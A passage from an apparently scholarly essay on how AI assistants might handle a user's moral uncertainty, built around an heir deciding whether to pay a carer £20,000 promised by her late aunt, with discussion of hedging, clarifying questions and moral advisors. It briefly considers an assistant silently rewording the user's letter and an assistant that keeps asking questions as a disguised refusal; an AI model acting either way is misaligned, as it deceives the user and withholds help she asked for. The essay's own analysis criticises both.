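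The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that a similar problem arises outside moral uncertainty, with tiny probabilities of astronomically good or bad outcomes. A general solution might help in both cases. Bostrom's parliament offers some protection, because a view with one delegate in a hundred cannot outvote the rest. An assistant has an extra reason to want this protection, because it reads messages from strangers. If it hedged by expected choiceworthiness, anyone who got it to give 1% credence to a sufficiently alarming view could decide what it wrote.

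Hedging can also be expensive for the user. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that almost everyone should give this argument some credence, and that other views also permit giving, so a cautious person would apparently have to give. They reply that she should also have some credence in the view that spending the money on herself and her family is best, all things considered. The −5 for full payment reflects a similar thought. If an assistant put 0 instead, paying in full would score 8, easily the highest.

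### Whose credences count

An assistant that hedges for the heir has to decide which credences to take the 0.4 from. Someone deciding alone would naturally use her own, but she could use either the credences she has or the ones her evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that in some circumstances one might use the beliefs of whoever is evaluating the decision. MacAskill and colleagues stay neutral between the credences a person has and those she ought to have. An assistant has to choose, because the choice can change the letter.

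The heir's own credences have the best claim to be used, because the decision is hers, but they may not be very accurate. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time, and they list vested interests among the causes of moral error. The heir is £20,000 better off if the will-only view is true, which may be part of the reason her credence in it is as high as 0.6.

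She has not stated any credences either. "I keep going back and forth" fits a credence in the promise view of 0.3 as well as it fits 0.6. With the numbers above, paying half has the highest expected choiceworthiness at 0.3, paying in full has the highest at 0.6, and refusing has the highest only below about 0.08. But the case against refusing depends on the −40, which the assistant also made up. If it had used 0 instead, the promise view would still rank the three acts in the same order, but refusing would score highest, at 6. MacAskill and colleagues allow for imprecise credences, but an imprecise credence often doesn't narrow the choice to the one letter the assistant has to write.

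An assistant could use its own credences, and it may know more of the arguments about promises than she does. But those credences would come from its training, and it would apply them to every user with a similar problem. This again raises OpenAI's worry about adjudicating morality for a very large number of people.

Or it could consult other people's opinions. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks how an all-purpose "AI Decider" should make decisions that affect people who disagree about morality. She distinguishes three kinds of solution:

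- A **moral solution** applies a moral theory or principle and largely ignores the details of the disagreement.
- A **compromise solution** looks for a fair outcome, as one would for a couple planning a holiday when one wants to ski and the other to snorkel.
- An **epistemic solution** treats each person's opinion as evidence of the truth, as one would if two friends disagreed about whether the cinema was open. The AI sets its credences by that evidence and then hedges.

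Robinson finds moral solutions the weakest, because people either disagree about which theory to apply or agree on too little to settle the case. She finds neither of the other two better in general. Either could produce decisions that people accept, and either could go badly wrong. She proposes choosing whichever approach carries the least moral risk, meaning the chance of getting things morally wrong and how bad that would be. That risk depends heavily on the quality of the evidence. An AI that inferred people's views on healthcare from their Amazon purchases might take a greater risk than one that consulted moral philosophers. But people who disagree about morality often also disagree about what counts as good evidence, and it is not obvious who would be an expert on promises to carers.

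Robinson assumes, for simplicity, that everyone affected by the AI Decider's decision counts equally, which here would include the carer. Suppose the carer is certain that the promise binds. Averaging her credence with the heir's gives 0.7. Paying in full then scores 12.5 and paying half scores 5.3. An arbitrator might reasonably decide this way, but the heir's assistant acts for the heir alone, so it should not quietly give the carer half the say.

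Robinson's test still applies to an assistant. This one would be relying on two sentences from the heir and numbers it made up. With evidence this poor, choosing the letter by calculation is risky, and mentioning a compromise that she can turn down is much safer.

### Silent hedging and open offers

An assistant could hedge without telling the heir, just by changing the wording of her letter. If she asked for a refusal, it might write "I am not able to make a payment at present." The words "at present" turn the refusal into a postponement, which is a sensible hedge if the promise may bind her. But she might sign the letter without noticing them, and the carer might wait months for money that the heir never meant to offer.

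The assistant has good reason to tell the heir that it hedged, because the hedge changes what she tells the carer. Every draft involves dozens of choices that the user never reviews, but most of them affect only how her message is expressed. If the assistant stayed silent, the heir would also be answerable for a decision she did not know she had made. Silence still has some merit, since hardly anyone wants a table of credences attached to a letter, and if the method is sound, she gets a better decision for less effort.

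She also would not know how it was made. *MET* (2026), a paper on moral reasoning in several languages, includes a prompt that tells a language model to select its own way of handling moral uncertainty, such as choosing the most probable answer, maximising expected value or choosing the least harmful outcome. If an assistant did this without telling its users, two heirs with identical doubts could receive different letters because the model had picked a different method for each.

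A finished letter also does not show how close the decision was. An heir who receives an offer of £10,000 cannot tell that it beat paying in full by 5.6 to 5. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that language models expressed indecision far less often than people did when allocating organs, and warned that this could hide morally relevant uncertainty and convey too much confidence.

Robinson imagines an AI that only predicts which decisions people would accept and supplies rationalisations to match. She thinks many people would rightly be uneasy about being subject to it. Much the same complaint about process applies to silent hedging, even when the heir would have accepted the outcome.

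The assistant could instead write the refusal the heir asked for and add a note underneath: "If you think there's a real chance that the promise binds you, you could offer her part of the money. I can draft that version too." The heir can then see the compromise and the reason for it, and she can correct the assistant. She may think that half payment would insult the carer, in which case the 5 in the table was wrong.

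An open offer still influences her. If the note named £10,000, she might settle on that figure just because it was there, whereas "part of the money" leaves the amount to her. Half payment is in the table only because it was one of the three options the assistant considered. The assistant could have considered a quarter of the money or payment in instalments, and if it had considered only refusing and paying in full, paying in full would have won.

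She also needs to know whether the compromise, a payment of £10,000, is a fair settlement between two people who disagree or a precaution in case the heir is wrong. A settlement makes sense even if she is certain that she owes nothing, but a precaution makes sense only if she has real doubts. The covering letter should be worded differently in each case.

### Whether her credences matter at all

Harman thinks this approach rests on a mistake. If what people ought to do depended on their moral credences, someone certain of a false moral view ought to act on it. Harman also holds that people are blameworthy only when they act as they ought not to, given their state of mind. It would follow that anyone who did something terrible in the sincere belief that it was required would be blameless. Harman denies that a false moral view excuses people in this way, and concludes that moral credences are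 usually irrelevant to what a person ought to do. That depends instead on the person's beliefs about the non-moral facts and on what morality actually requires.

In Harman's example, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure he should. But he has been listening to speeches by a conservative who holds that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, and Bob now gives that view 10% credence. If the wrong is grave enough on that view, hedging requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks Bob should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he did not.

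If Harman is right, the heir's credences of 0.6 and 0.4 don't affect whether she should pay. That depends on what she believes her aunt said and on whether such promises really do bind heirs. An assistant that calculated the expected choiceworthiness of each letter would be answering a question irrelevant to what she should do.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that certainty alone does not excuse anyone. Susan has an excuse for splitting the drug because she did her best to find out what was right, whereas someone who acted on blind faith would have none. Harman acknowledges that the premise about excuses is controversial, although the lay people in Theisen's study would presumably agree with it, since they did not accept moral ignorance as an excuse.

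Bob's case is harder to answer. A defender of hedging can reply that it should be based on the credences Bob ought to have, and the speeches may have given him no good reason to raise his credence above zero. This reply seems right, but it would require an assistant to judge which of a user's moral views deserve any credence. That difficulty does not arise for the heir, whose two views are both respectable, but it would if Bob asked for help with a message to Sue.

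Harman's view is also hard for an assistant to follow, because the assistant knows no better than the heir whether the promise binds. It could still use part of the view by drawing the heir's attention to the facts that would make refusing wrong, such as whether the carer turned down other work because she was counting on the money.

Hicks, in *Non-Ideal Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain*, takes a position between the two. Like Harman, Hicks holds that moral requirements are objective. But Hicks thinks uncertainty changes what a person ought to do, because it limits what she can do. The principle is that "morally ought implies agentially can", which means people ought to do only what they can do by responding to reasons, given the kind of agents they currently are.

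Responding to a reason takes several steps. To give medicine to a sick cat for the right reason, a person has to notice that the cat is sick, see that this matters, see that it counts in favour of giving the medicine, and be moved by it. To respond well, she must also see how strong the reason is. The heir may manage everything except judging the reason's strength. She knows about the promise and it troubles her, but she can't tell whether it is a strong enough reason to give up £20,000. If so, she may not be able to make the promise her reason for paying in full today.

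That does not excuse her. Hicks gives the example of someone whose grudge prevents them from making amends with an enemy. They ought to do something they can do now, such as going to therapy, that will enable them to make amends later. For the heir, the equivalent might be visiting the carer or rereading her aunt's letters.

This counts against silent hedging in particular. For Hicks, an action is compromised if it depends on an intervening event, something outside the agent that affects how she acts. If the heir pays because an assistant reworded her letter without her noticing, her payment looks rather like such an action. An open offer avoids this problem because she can consider the reason for it and respond.

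Hicks's theory may require too little of people who cannot see the reasons against what they are doing. At the extreme, it might imply that people with false moral beliefs ought to behave horribly. Hicks considers this case and argues that, on plausible assumptions about value and psychology, the conclusion does not follow for typical people. Someone who favours hedging could accept much of the theory and add that weighing up the stakes is one thing a morally uncertain person can do.

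### Keeping options open

The heir could also hedge by waiting. The assistant might suggest a holding letter: "Thank you for writing about the £20,000. I have not decided yet, and I will give you an answer by the end of the month." She needs no credences or scores to send it, and she can still choose any of the three acts afterwards.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave similar advice about AI systems in general during an online discussion of Christiano's definition of alignment. He thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they do.

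Wei Dai, another participant, asked how the AI could tell which actions were reversible before it knew what people valued. Nobody can undo all the consequences of an action, so calling an action reversible means that one can undo the consequences that matter, and which ones matter depends on one's values.

The heir's refusal is an example. If only the money matters, she can reverse it by sending a cheque in the spring, but if it also matters that the carer was told her years of work had earned her nothing, the cheque would not undo that. Paying is no easier to classify as reversible or irreversible, because the heir is unlikely to get the money back, but on the promise view she would have no reason to want it back.

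Dai accepted that Shah's advice could work when the uncertainty is small, because one could then avoid every action that is irreversible and high-impact according to any values with significant credence. When the uncertainty is large, almost every action is irreversible and high-impact according to some such values. Dai's example was a negative utilitarian, someone whose overriding aim is to reduce suffering, who might conclude that they should devote all their resources to preventing the technological progress that leads to space colonisation. Using those resources for anything else would then be an irreversible loss.

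The heir's uncertainty is small in Dai's sense. She has two views in mind, and a short delay does little lasting damage on either, so the holding letter is a reasonable hedge. It is less reasonable if the carer is counting on the money for rent that is due, because on the promise view the heir is then late in paying a debt to someone who needs it. The assistant doesn't know whether the carer is in that position, but the heir might. A month's delay will help the heir only if she can learn something meanwhile that would change her decision.

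## Asking the user questions

A delay helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. The assistant can often learn something at once by asking the heir a question. It should first weigh, by Christiano's rule, how much the choice matters to her, how confident it already is and how annoying the question would be. It can get this wrong, for instance by misjudging when it may interrupt and so not asking a question it should have.

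### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists combine importance and confidence in a single figure, the value of information. They normally apply it to facts, as when an ice-cream seller considers paying for a weather forecast before renting a stall. MacAskill and colleagues extend it to moral information, meaning anything that ought to change a person's credence in a basic moral claim, such as an argument or an experience. The calculation is the same:

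*Value of an answer = expected choiceworthiness of the best act after hearing the answer (averaged over the possible answers) − expected choiceworthiness of the best act without it*

Suppose the assistant asks, "Did your aunt tell you about the promise?" If she did and the heir didn't object, the aunt may have died believing the heir would pay, which strengthens the case that the promise binds the heir. Suppose also that yes and no are equally likely, and that a yes would raise the credence in the promise view from 0.4 to 0.7, while a no would lower it to 0.1.

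| Answer | Credence in promise view | Refuse | Pay half | Pay in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | −25 | 5.3 | 12.5 |
| No | 0.1 | 5 | 5.9 | −2.5 |

If the user answers yes, the best act is to pay in full, which scores 12.5. If the user answers no, it is to pay half, which scores 5.9. The average is 9.2, compared with 5.6 for the best act without asking, a gain of 3.6. The assistant should ask if the trouble of answering, including Christiano's annoyance, is less than 3.6 on the same scale.

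An answer that settled the moral issue would be worth more. The heir would have a 0.6 chance of learning that she may refuse, which scores 10, and a 0.4 chance of learning that she must pay in full, which scores 20. The average is 14, so this answer would be worth 8.4.

On this measure, a question is worth nothing if its answer can't change which act is best. Paying half is best for any credence between about 0.08 and 0.42, so a question that could move the credence only to 0.39 or 0.41 would waste the heir's time. MacAskill and colleagues leave out peace of mind, which might matter a good deal to her. The value of a question grows with the stakes. If the aunt had promised £200 and every score were a hundredth as large, the same question would be worth only 0.036 but would be just as annoying.

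An assistant that is choosing or suggesting a letter gains the full 3.6 from asking the heir whether her aunt told her. An heir who is making up her own mind may gain much less, because she already knows the answer, and the question helps her only if it makes her notice that the conversation with her aunt matters. The moral question is different because neither of them knows the answer.

Her answer to the moral question would also be fallible. MacAskill and colleagues show how much this matters with the example of a foundation that has $10 million to spend on either malaria prevention or better conditions for hens. Its leader thinks there is only a 1% chance that the hens' conditions matter at all, but if they do, the grant for hens would do far more good. The leader should be willing to spend 27% of the budget to find out for certain. If philosophical argument gets such questions right 90%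 of the time, she should spend up to 18.5% of the budget on it. At 75% reliability the figure falls to 2.9%, and at 70% it is zero.

The same thing happens to the heir if the assistant asks her to sleep on it and then say whether she thinks the promise binds her.

| Chance that her verdict is right | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8.40 |
| 90% | 5.10 |
| 75% | 2.85 |
| 60% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0 |

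MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people estimate how much reflection would help by looking at how often and how much it has changed their views before, counting only changes that the evidence warranted. The heir keeps changing her mind and then changing it back, so her record gives little reason to expect that more reflection would help.

### Questions she can answer and questions she may not be able to

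The heir may have no view about her aunt's promise until the assistant asks for one, whereas someone who prefers oranges has probably known it for years. Kanwal and Tran's review suggests that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. If the heir does that, her "yes, I suppose I do owe her something" is partly a product of the question. The value-of-information calculation treats an answer as evidence of a view the user already held. An answer she has just made up may still be a good start on a decision, but the assistant should not treat it as such evidence.

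It helps to separate the things an assistant might ask about.

| Subject | Example | Can she answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | "Did the carer give up other work because of the promise?" | Often, or she can find out |
| The instruction | "Should the letter mention the promise, or only the will?" | Usually at once |
| Her values | "What would make a promise of your aunt's binding on you?" | Perhaps only by working it out as she replies |
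| How she wants to decide | "Do you want a letter to send today, or help with deciding first?" | Usually, even while undecided |

Factual questions are the safest, although the choice of facts is not quite neutral. Asking whether the carer gave up other work draws attention to a reason to pay, and asking whether the aunt had years in which to change her will draws attention to a reason to refuse. (A leading question can be a form of persuasion, which belongs with the evidence on hidden influence.)

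The most useful question for someone in the heir's state is probably how she wants to decide. The assistant can ask it without assuming anything about what she owes, and can learn from her reply whether she wants only the letter, a possible compromise or a discussion. She might say "just write it" because she is tired, but then she has at least chosen to stop deliberating for the evening.

Existing assistants mostly ask about things other than morality. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and used Claude to classify why the agent had stopped. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21%, and to clarify a vague request in 13%. Missing passwords or access accounted for 12%, and approval before an action for 11%.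 These questions about facts and instructions are to be expected in programming, where the user usually knows what the program is for.

### Helping someone who is still learning what she wants

Researchers often model this kind of help as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine act together to maximise a shared reward. In the version in *AssistanceZero* (2025), the person's actions depend on the reward, while the machine has to infer the reward from what has happened so far. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states the usual assumption that the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not. Under that assumption, a question about the objective always has an answer, and the machine only has to decide whether the answer is worth the interruption.

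Some versions relax the assumption a little. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to change from round to round, but the sequence is fixed before play starts, so the assistant cannot influence it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the person wants recommendations because she cannot identify better acts on her own, but she still has a utility function, a numerical measure of what she values, for the machine to learn about.

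*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the person knows what she wants. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and the player must find the best one by trying them. In the assistive version, the person names the machine she wants to play, a robot decides which one to play, and only the person sees the payout. The robot has to infer what is good for her from her requests while she is still learning it herself.

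If the user already knows which machine is best and only slips occasionally, the robot can play whichever machine she has requested most often, and the two of them will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long they play. If she is still learning which machine is best, the same policy can fail permanently. A bad early payout can put her off the best machine. The robot then mistakes her avoidance for a preference, and she never sees the evidence that would have changed her mind.

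Chan and colleagues then ran simulations with four machines, 50 rounds and five kinds of learner. For four of the five, a robot that wrongly assumed the person knew what she wanted did worse than no robot. Robots that correctly modelled how the person was learning helped all four of the learners that had room to improve. In another version, the robot could either play or let the person play. It typically began by trying the machines so that she could see the payouts, then watched what she chose, and finally played the machine she seemed to favour.

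The people who learned best alone were not always the easiest to help. One simple strategy for choosing between slot machines is to stay with a machine after a win and switch after a loss. This strategy performs poorly alone, but with a robot's help it did almost as well as the best unassisted strategy, because the robot could tell from each choice whether the previous one had won.

The heir could do the equivalent of trying the machines by reading a refusal and an offer side by side. The assistant could draft both and ask what she thinks of each. A blunt reaction ("I couldn't send her that") would help it more than a polite one. If the assistant drafted only the refusal and took her silence as agreement, it would be making the mistake that Chan and colleagues warn about.

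The analogy has limits. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple strategies in place of real people. More importantly, their players receive payouts that reliably show how good each machine is. The heir may feel relieved when she reads the refusal, but that could be because refusing is right or because the matter would be over. And if she is forming her values rather than discovering them, as Wang thinks people sometimes do in hard choices, there is no payout for her to discover. The model shows that assistants should not assume users know what they want, but it doesn't cover how to help someone who hasn't yet formed a view.

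### The Socratic assistant

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose that an AI should help people reason about morality mainly by questioning them. They reject machines that make moral decisions for people. They also reject tools that recommend whatever fits a user's stated values, because such tools give users no reason to question those values. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* makes the related criticism that people's values often change, and that people may not explicitly hold or even recognise them.

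The user of the Socratic assistant proposes a solution, the assistant tests her reasoning, and she then makes the decision. The assistant checks her factual premises, asks what she means by her terms and points out errors in her logic. It also tells her about the main positions in ethics and about common opinion, warns her if she is too tired or hungry to think well, and advises her on how to carry out her decision.

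Asking questions would suit a morally confused heir. If she thinks that every promise binds but that unwritten ones do not, the assistant would ask how both can be true. If she thinks the law settles the matter, the assistant would ask why. Hedging could not correct either mistake. An heir who is merely uncertain has less to gain from questions, because she could answer every one sensibly and still have a credence of 0.4.

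Lara and Deckers want the assistant to be free of any particular ethical theory, but they also want it to test whether a judgement is ethically plausible. *AI Moral Enhancement* observes that this function suggests some substantive moral content, although Lara and Deckers present it as neutral. Some of their sample questions are closer to statements. For example, an assistant that asks "Do you know that this is not a common value?" is telling the user that she is in a minority, and she might reasonably hear it as a hint to reconsider.

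The assistant also needs some moral judgement to know what to ask, for example to see that the carer's lost earnings deserve a question and the colour of her front door does not. Yet Lara and Deckers argue that computers cannot make moral judgements because they lack emotional sensitivity. Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* describes a later version, SocrAI, that would count as capable of autonomous moral reasoning. This makes it easier to see how the assistant could come up with good questions, but it is then harder to regard it as merely a midwife to the user's own thoughts, as the original proposal describes it.

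A more sceptical worry is that the user might learn nothing lasting. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites Nyholm's conclusion that using AI to act as if one were more intelligent is easier than becoming more intelligent. The heir might reason well for half an hour under questioning and be no better at it the next time a relative asks her for money. That may be enough for the letter, but it would not achieve Lara and Deckers's aim of teaching people to reason ethically.

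They also expect users to find conclusions reached this way more persuasive than advice from other people, partly because users would be proud of decisions that felt like their own. They see this persuasiveness as an advantage, but it would be a serious problem if the questions were slanted.

Having the user write down their thoughts first may reduce that risk. In the user study for *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), an AI agent that helps people reflect on personal decisions, participants wrote without help until they had nothing to add. The agent then joined in, and it avoided directive advice. If the heir also wrote first, she would have a record of what she thought before the assistant asked her anything.

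### Whether models ask, and how users respond

For most of their history, language models have rarely asked users to clarify their questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 trivia questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" (there are several films). When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones reasonably well, often 60–80% of the time. But when simply given the question, they nearly always answered it. Even the models that asked most did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and giving them relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask less. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards models for answering but not for admitting doubt.

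Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that when models were only prompted to ask clarifying questions, they either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The paper instead trains the model with two rewards, one based on whether it asks when a query is ambiguous and the other on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. The second reward would be hard to compute for the heir's question, because nobody can supply the correct answer to train on.

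Newer models ask more often, but not always at a useful time. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from 84 tasks and then gave it to AI agents at different points in the work. On one set of tasks, agents that were never told the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Telling them a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but telling them 30% of the way through raised it only to 50%, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Supplying missing inputs, such as which data to use, still helped until about halfway through.

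Gulati and colleagues also let three models choose whether to ask questions, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The questions came about halfway through the work on average, which is far too late for a question about the goal.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) may have the most relevant results for the heir. It tested five models, each in four harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools), on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs. The instructions left out the goal in some runs, the context in others, and the constraints, such as which files the agent was allowed to open, in others.

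Agents without a clear goal often failed to finish. Agents that weren't told the constraints finished 77.5% of the time, slightly more often than agents with full instructions, but they kept to those constraints in only 4.7% of runs and never did both in the same run. Huang and colleagues estimated that if users had fully answered every question the agents asked, the success rate would have risen by about 24 percentage points where the goal was missing and by about 3 where the constraints were missing. Agents rarely asked about constraints, presumably because they could keep working without them.

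A moral doubt is more like a missing constraint than a missing goal. The assistant can finish the heir's letter without knowing whether the promise binds her, so the task doesn't require it to ask. The comparison is loose, because none of these studies tested moral doubts and the heir states hers openly. Still, it suggests that an assistant that asks only when it is stuck will rarely ask about what troubles her.

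Asking questions can affect how carefully users check an assistant's recommendations. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, with an AI assistant. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the brief. Those who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also spent less time checking, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones.

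Users were especially likely to miss an error in the part of the decision that a question had covered. Someone shopping for a smart lock might say she wanted a professional to install it, and then accept a plan that included a professional installer but missed her one-week deadline. The study found no change in trust, so she need not have trusted the assistant more in general. She may just have felt that they had already dealt with installation.

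These were consumer choices where mistakes could be checked, and people may read a letter to a bereaved carer more carefully than a plan for a lock. But the heir could easily answer two questions about the letter's tone, feel understood, and sign a draft that says "I have decided" when she has not. If the assistant asks questions first, it should point out any line in the draft that goes beyond her answers.

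### Objections to asking

Questions cause delay. If the heir is at her keyboard, the delay is about a minute, and the assistant can avoid even that by giving her a draft along with the question. Her answer becomes less useful as people commit themselves, but a draft commits nobody until she sends it. A question that needs a week of thought causes a longer delay, which also affects the carer.

Questions also burden the user. The heir asked for a letter, and she may have spent the day answering questions from a bank and a solicitor. On average, the question about her aunt gains 3.6 of the 8.4 that certainty would be worth, and further questions about what her aunt said may gain none of the remaining 4.8. The assistant would usually do better to ask the one question most likely to change the letter than to ask several.

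Sometimes the user isn't there to answer. Suppose the heir has an AI agent handle the estate's correspondence overnight, and it finds an email in which her aunt mentions the promise. The agent can finish the rest of the post, draft two replies to the carer and leave both for the heir. Huang and colleagues similarly recommend that agents ask before they take the actions that depend on the answer. Asking first need not slow agents down much, since only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface appeared irreversible in the company's data. Its example of an irreversible action was emailing a customer. If a reply is due before morning, the agent needs a fallback, such as a holding letter, which it should have agreed with the heir before she went to bed.

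The hardest objection to answer is that questions can be evasive. An assistant that asks five questions and never writes the letter has refused without admitting it. An assistant can also use a question to avoid saying something it knows. If the heir believes that her legal right settles the matter, telling her that it doesn't is quicker and more direct than asking, "Have you considered whether the law is the whole story?" She may also answer every question honestly and then write, "I still don't know. What is there to be said on each side?" If the assistant replies with another question, it withholds the help she has just asked for.

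## Laying out the considerations, with or without a recommendation

If the heir asks for the considerations on each side, the assistant can give her the reasons for paying and the reasons for refusing, and leave the verdict to her. She doesn't need settled credences to use the answer, and the assistant doesn't need to know whether the promise binds her. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* that helping someone with a morally hard situation doesn't require being sure what is right.

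Reasons can also help her when she has no grounds for trusting their source. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish learning by deference from learning by inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to take his word for it, but if he points at the window, she can see for herself. In another example, Sonja is a biologist, and Rahij, who knows nothing about her statistics, has a running joke that she has messed them up in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises that there is a mistake in the statistics.

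An assistant's reasons can work the same way. If it writes, "She may have turned down other work because of the promise," the heir can find out whether that is true, instead of just deciding whether to trust the advice "You should pay."

The reasons also remain useful when new facts emerge. Suppose she pays because the assistant told her to, then discovers that her aunt had already given the carer £15,000. She would have to ask the assistant again. If she had decided to pay because the carer was relying on the money, she could work out for herself what difference the earlier gift makes.

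### A sample answer

A short answer to the heir might read:

> One reason to pay is that your aunt seems to have given her word, and the carer may have made plans around it. If your aunt told you about the promise and you didn't object, she may also have died believing you would keep it. One reason to refuse is that your aunt could have put the money in her will and didn't. It is far from obvious that a promise passes to whoever inherits, and you may need the money. The most important things are probably how definite the promise was and whether the carer gave anything up because of it. You could also pay part of the sum.

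This looks even-handed, with three reasons on each side, but the assistant had to make a lot of choices to write it.

The assistant chose which six considerations to include. It could have added that the carer is the only witness to the promise, which would help the case for refusing, or that the carer sat with the aunt through her last illness, which would help the case for paying. There is no agreed list of the reasons that bear on a promise like this one, so the assistant had no neutral way to choose six. The equal numbers could also mislead the heir if she took three reasons on each side to mean a tie.

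The assistant also chose which case to present first. Because the case for paying comes first, the case for refusing reads like a reply to it. In the opposite order, the promise would read like an objection to her plan. An assistant could pick the order at random, which would balance this effect across thousands of users, but each user would still see only one version.

The reasons for paying are slightly longer, and one of them is much more vivid. The aunt who died believing that her niece would keep her word is likely to stay in the heir's mind longer than the remark about who inherits a promise. The assistant could have made the other side just as vivid by describing the aunt going through her will with a solicitor and never mentioning the carer.

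Finally, the assistant called two facts the most important. Both concern the strength of the carer's claim, not the heir's own needs. Without that sentence, the heir might assume that all six reasons count equally, so leaving it out would not make the answer neutral. If the assistant thinks some reasons matter much more than others, an unranked list misleads her about its view.

### Reasons to add a recommendation

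The assistant's answer probably favors one side already, so the assistant could say which. It might add: "If the promise was definite, I would pay at least part of it. If it was a passing remark, I think you can fairly refuse." The heir can discount a stated opinion more easily than one she has to infer from the order of the paragraphs.

A recommendation may also help her weigh the reasons. Someone who has gone back and forth for three weeks has probably thought of most of them already, and her difficulty is deciding how much each one matters. A friend who listed six considerations and then said nothing more would seem to be avoiding the question.

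A recommendation raises OpenAI's worry about adjudicating morality. Making the recommendation conditional reduces this problem a little, because the result then depends on facts that the heir knows and the assistant doesn't. But the assistant has still decided that a definite promise counts for more than the wording of the will. Company rules differ on whether the assistant should volunteer such a view or wait for her to ask.

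### Advice based on the user's own commitments

An assistant could avoid relying on its own moral views by working from the user's. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that does this. The user enters her moral criteria, and the software gathers the relevant facts and tells her which option fits her criteria best. Someone who cares about animals, for instance, could ask it for a restaurant that doesn't buy from intensive farms.

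"The Artificial Moral Advisor" (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2018) proposes an AI advisor based on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no personal stake, is free of emotion and judges consistently. Unlike Firth's observer, the advisor would give advice relative to the user, in the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". A panel of moral experts would add some basic filters so that it never recommended killing or stealing, for example.

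The heir doesn't know whether to tell the advisor that families should honour their members' promises or tell it to go by what people put in writing. It would advise her to pay in the first case and to refuse in the second.

Giubilini and Savulescu recognise that many people couldn't state a moral theory of their own, and suggest several ways around this. The advisor could ask the user what she thinks is right in various situations and work out rules from her answers. It could rank all the options by how well they fit her standards instead of naming only the best one. Or she could choose a ready-made advisor, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. That would suit someone who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know what Catholic teaching implies about a particular case.

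Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that the proposal doesn't fit human psychology. It assumes that each person has a fairly stable set of values, which she could state if she thought carefully enough. But people's moral priorities change with the context, their experiences and how a question is framed. According to Liu and colleagues, a person is never free of these influences, so there is no point at which she could enter her "true" values. They also consider this variability useful, because it lets people respond to new situations. The heir might describe her principles one way on the evening of the funeral and another way after reading the carer's letter, and on their view neither description would be more real than the other.

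This objection is most serious for an advisor that stores a profile and keeps applying it. An assistant that asks again in each conversation would at least work from her current views, but if she held two conflicting views at once, it would still have to choose between them.

A ready-made advisor would also leave the heir with a choice to make. Liu and colleagues return to Sartre's student, torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he consults a priest, he picks one whose leanings he knows, so he has already partly chosen the advice he will get. An heir who picked an advisor known for being strict about promises would likewise have partly chosen her advice.

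Liu and colleagues also expect people to accept the advice that suits them and reject the rest. They cite studies in which people's willingness to act on an AI's judgement depended on whether it matched their existing moral and political intuitions. If the advisor then learned from what its users accepted, it would gradually come to endorse whatever they already favoured. The heir has £20,000 at stake, so she has an obvious motive to be selective.

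Another, more sweeping objection is that a user who can tell good moral advice from bad hardly needs any. That seems too strong. People often recognise a good argument they would never have thought of, just as they can follow a proof they couldn't have discovered. The objection does apply to an advisor that gives only verdicts, because the user then has no argument to assess.

When a user's commitments are unsettled, an advisor can still help by showing her what each of them would imply. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine someone who wants to be as altruistic as utilitarianism demands, and his advisor tells him to give half his income to charity. He might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that he isn't a utilitarian after all. Philosophers call the result of such adjustments reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and her judgements about particular cases fit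 together.

The assistant could test the heir's views by asking, "If you take on all your aunt's promises, you would also owe her neighbour the car she promised him. Does that seem right?" If she thinks not, her principle was too broad, and she can look for what distinguishes the carer's case, perhaps the years of work.

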